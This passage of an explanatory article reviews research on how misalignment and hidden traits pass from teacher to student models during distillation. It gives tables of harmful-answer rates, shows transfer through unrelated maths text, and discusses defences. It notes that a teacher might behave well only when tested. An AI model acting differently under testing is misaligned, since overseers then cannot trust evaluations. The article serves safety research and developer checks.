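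The original Llama model gave harmful answers only 6.7% of the time on the four kinds of request for which the paper reports that model's rate. On-policy distillation passed on more misalignment than fine-tuning in all three models, and about as much as off-policy distillation.

Askin and colleagues tested whether the result arose because the student occasionally wrote something harmful and the teacher rewarded it. Removing such answers before each update hardly changed the result. For Llama, the rate was 39.6% with the filter and 39.3% without it.

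Misalignment also transferred when the text consisted of official solutions to maths problems, so mildly bad advice that the filter missed can't fully explain the transfer. After training on the misaligned teacher's probabilities for these solutions, Llama gave harmful answers 21.8% of the time on those four kinds of request. The solutions themselves can't have taught this, because training on them with a teacher identical to the student would have left the student unchanged.

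### The teacher sets the direction

In ordinary fine-tuning, the teacher also writes the text, so we can't separate the teacher's effect from the text's. Askin and colleagues separated them by having one misaligned model write the answers and another supply the probabilities. The table shows how often the Qwen student gave harmful answers to two kinds of request.

| Teacher's harmful training | Writer's harmful training | Medical tutoring | Sports summaries |
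|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 65.2% | 25.8% |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 61.5% | 26.5% |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 5.0% | 19.5% |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 8.5% | 24.5% |

Changing the teacher affected where the student misbehaved, but changing the writer made little difference. The choice of requests mainly affected how much misalignment transferred. After on-policy distillation on 1,200 answers to varied requests, Llama gave harmful answers to the four kinds of request 67.2% of the time. After distillation on 7,500 maths answers, the rate was only 24.5%, perhaps because fewer of the differences between teacher and student show up in maths.

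The same process can repair a student. Askin and colleagues took misaligned Llama students that gave harmful answers 75.3% of the time and distilled them from the original model. The rate fell to 0.4% when the training text consisted of ordinary requests, and to 3.3% even when it consisted of the harmful answers that had caused the misalignment. This is possible because the student learned from the teacher's probabilities rather than from the text itself. At each point in a harmful answer, a well-behaved teacher can give more probability to a safer continuation.

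However, the teacher was an earlier version of the student, from before its harmful training. The experiment therefore shows that an aligned teacher can restore recently lost behaviour, but not that it can create good behaviour in a model that never had it. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect when distillation from a student's earlier version undid its reinforcement learning.

### How transfer grows with the trait

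König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, varied how badly the teacher behaved. They used a steering vector to weaken refusals in two chat models, had each model answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and fine-tuned copies of the original models on the answers. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that each model answered unsafely.

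| Strength of steering | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

The students in the first row learned from unsteered teachers, so they show the effect of fine-tuning alone. To measure transfer, König and colleagues divided the student's increase over this control by the steered teacher's increase over the unsteered teacher. For Qwen, this ratio rose steadily from 0.32 at a strength of 0.10 to (60 − 6)/(92 − 4) = 0.61 at the highest strength. For Llama, it stayed near zero up to a strength of 0.15, then rose to 0.25 and then 0.32.

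The Llama result suggests that a student's behaviour can be a poor guide to its teacher's. At a steering strength of 0.15, the student looked almost as safe as the control, although its teacher answered 45% of harmful requests. The exact threshold is uncertain because there was only one student per setting, and 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs at the highest strength were garbled. The researchers also didn't try steering in random directions, so part of the effect might come from disturbing the teacher in any way at all.

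### Checking the teacher as well as its data

A student can learn more easily from a teacher that shares its base model, but it can also pick up unintended traits more easily. A teacher with a different base model reduces this risk when the training data is something like numbers, but protects less when the student learns from ordinary writing or the teacher's probabilities. Developers therefore need to test the teacher itself, including on subjects that the training data won't cover. They should also vary the kind of request, because in Askin and colleagues' experiments misalignment spread more easily from medical advice to financial advice than from medical advice to medical summaries.

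Testing a teacher's behaviour may not reveal how much it will pass on, either. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference by training them on documents that stated it at either the beginning or the end. Both groups expressed the preference about equally, but the teachers whose documents stated it at the beginning passed on much less of it. Cloud and colleagues also warn that a teacher might behave well only when it is being tested. For this reason, the *Nature* paper recommends examining where models and their training data came from, as well as how the models behave.

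Holding the student close to its original behaviour does not reliably prevent hidden traits from transferring. In the digit experiment, a penalty for departing from that behaviour, strongest early in training, reduced the student's accuracy only from 55% to 49%. Feng and colleagues found that penalising changes to the parameters strengthened the transfer of preferences. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a way to detect and prevent transfer without knowing which trait to look for. A developer who suspects a particular trait can check more directly by training one student with the proposed teacher and another with a version of that teacher known to lack the trait, then comparing the two students.
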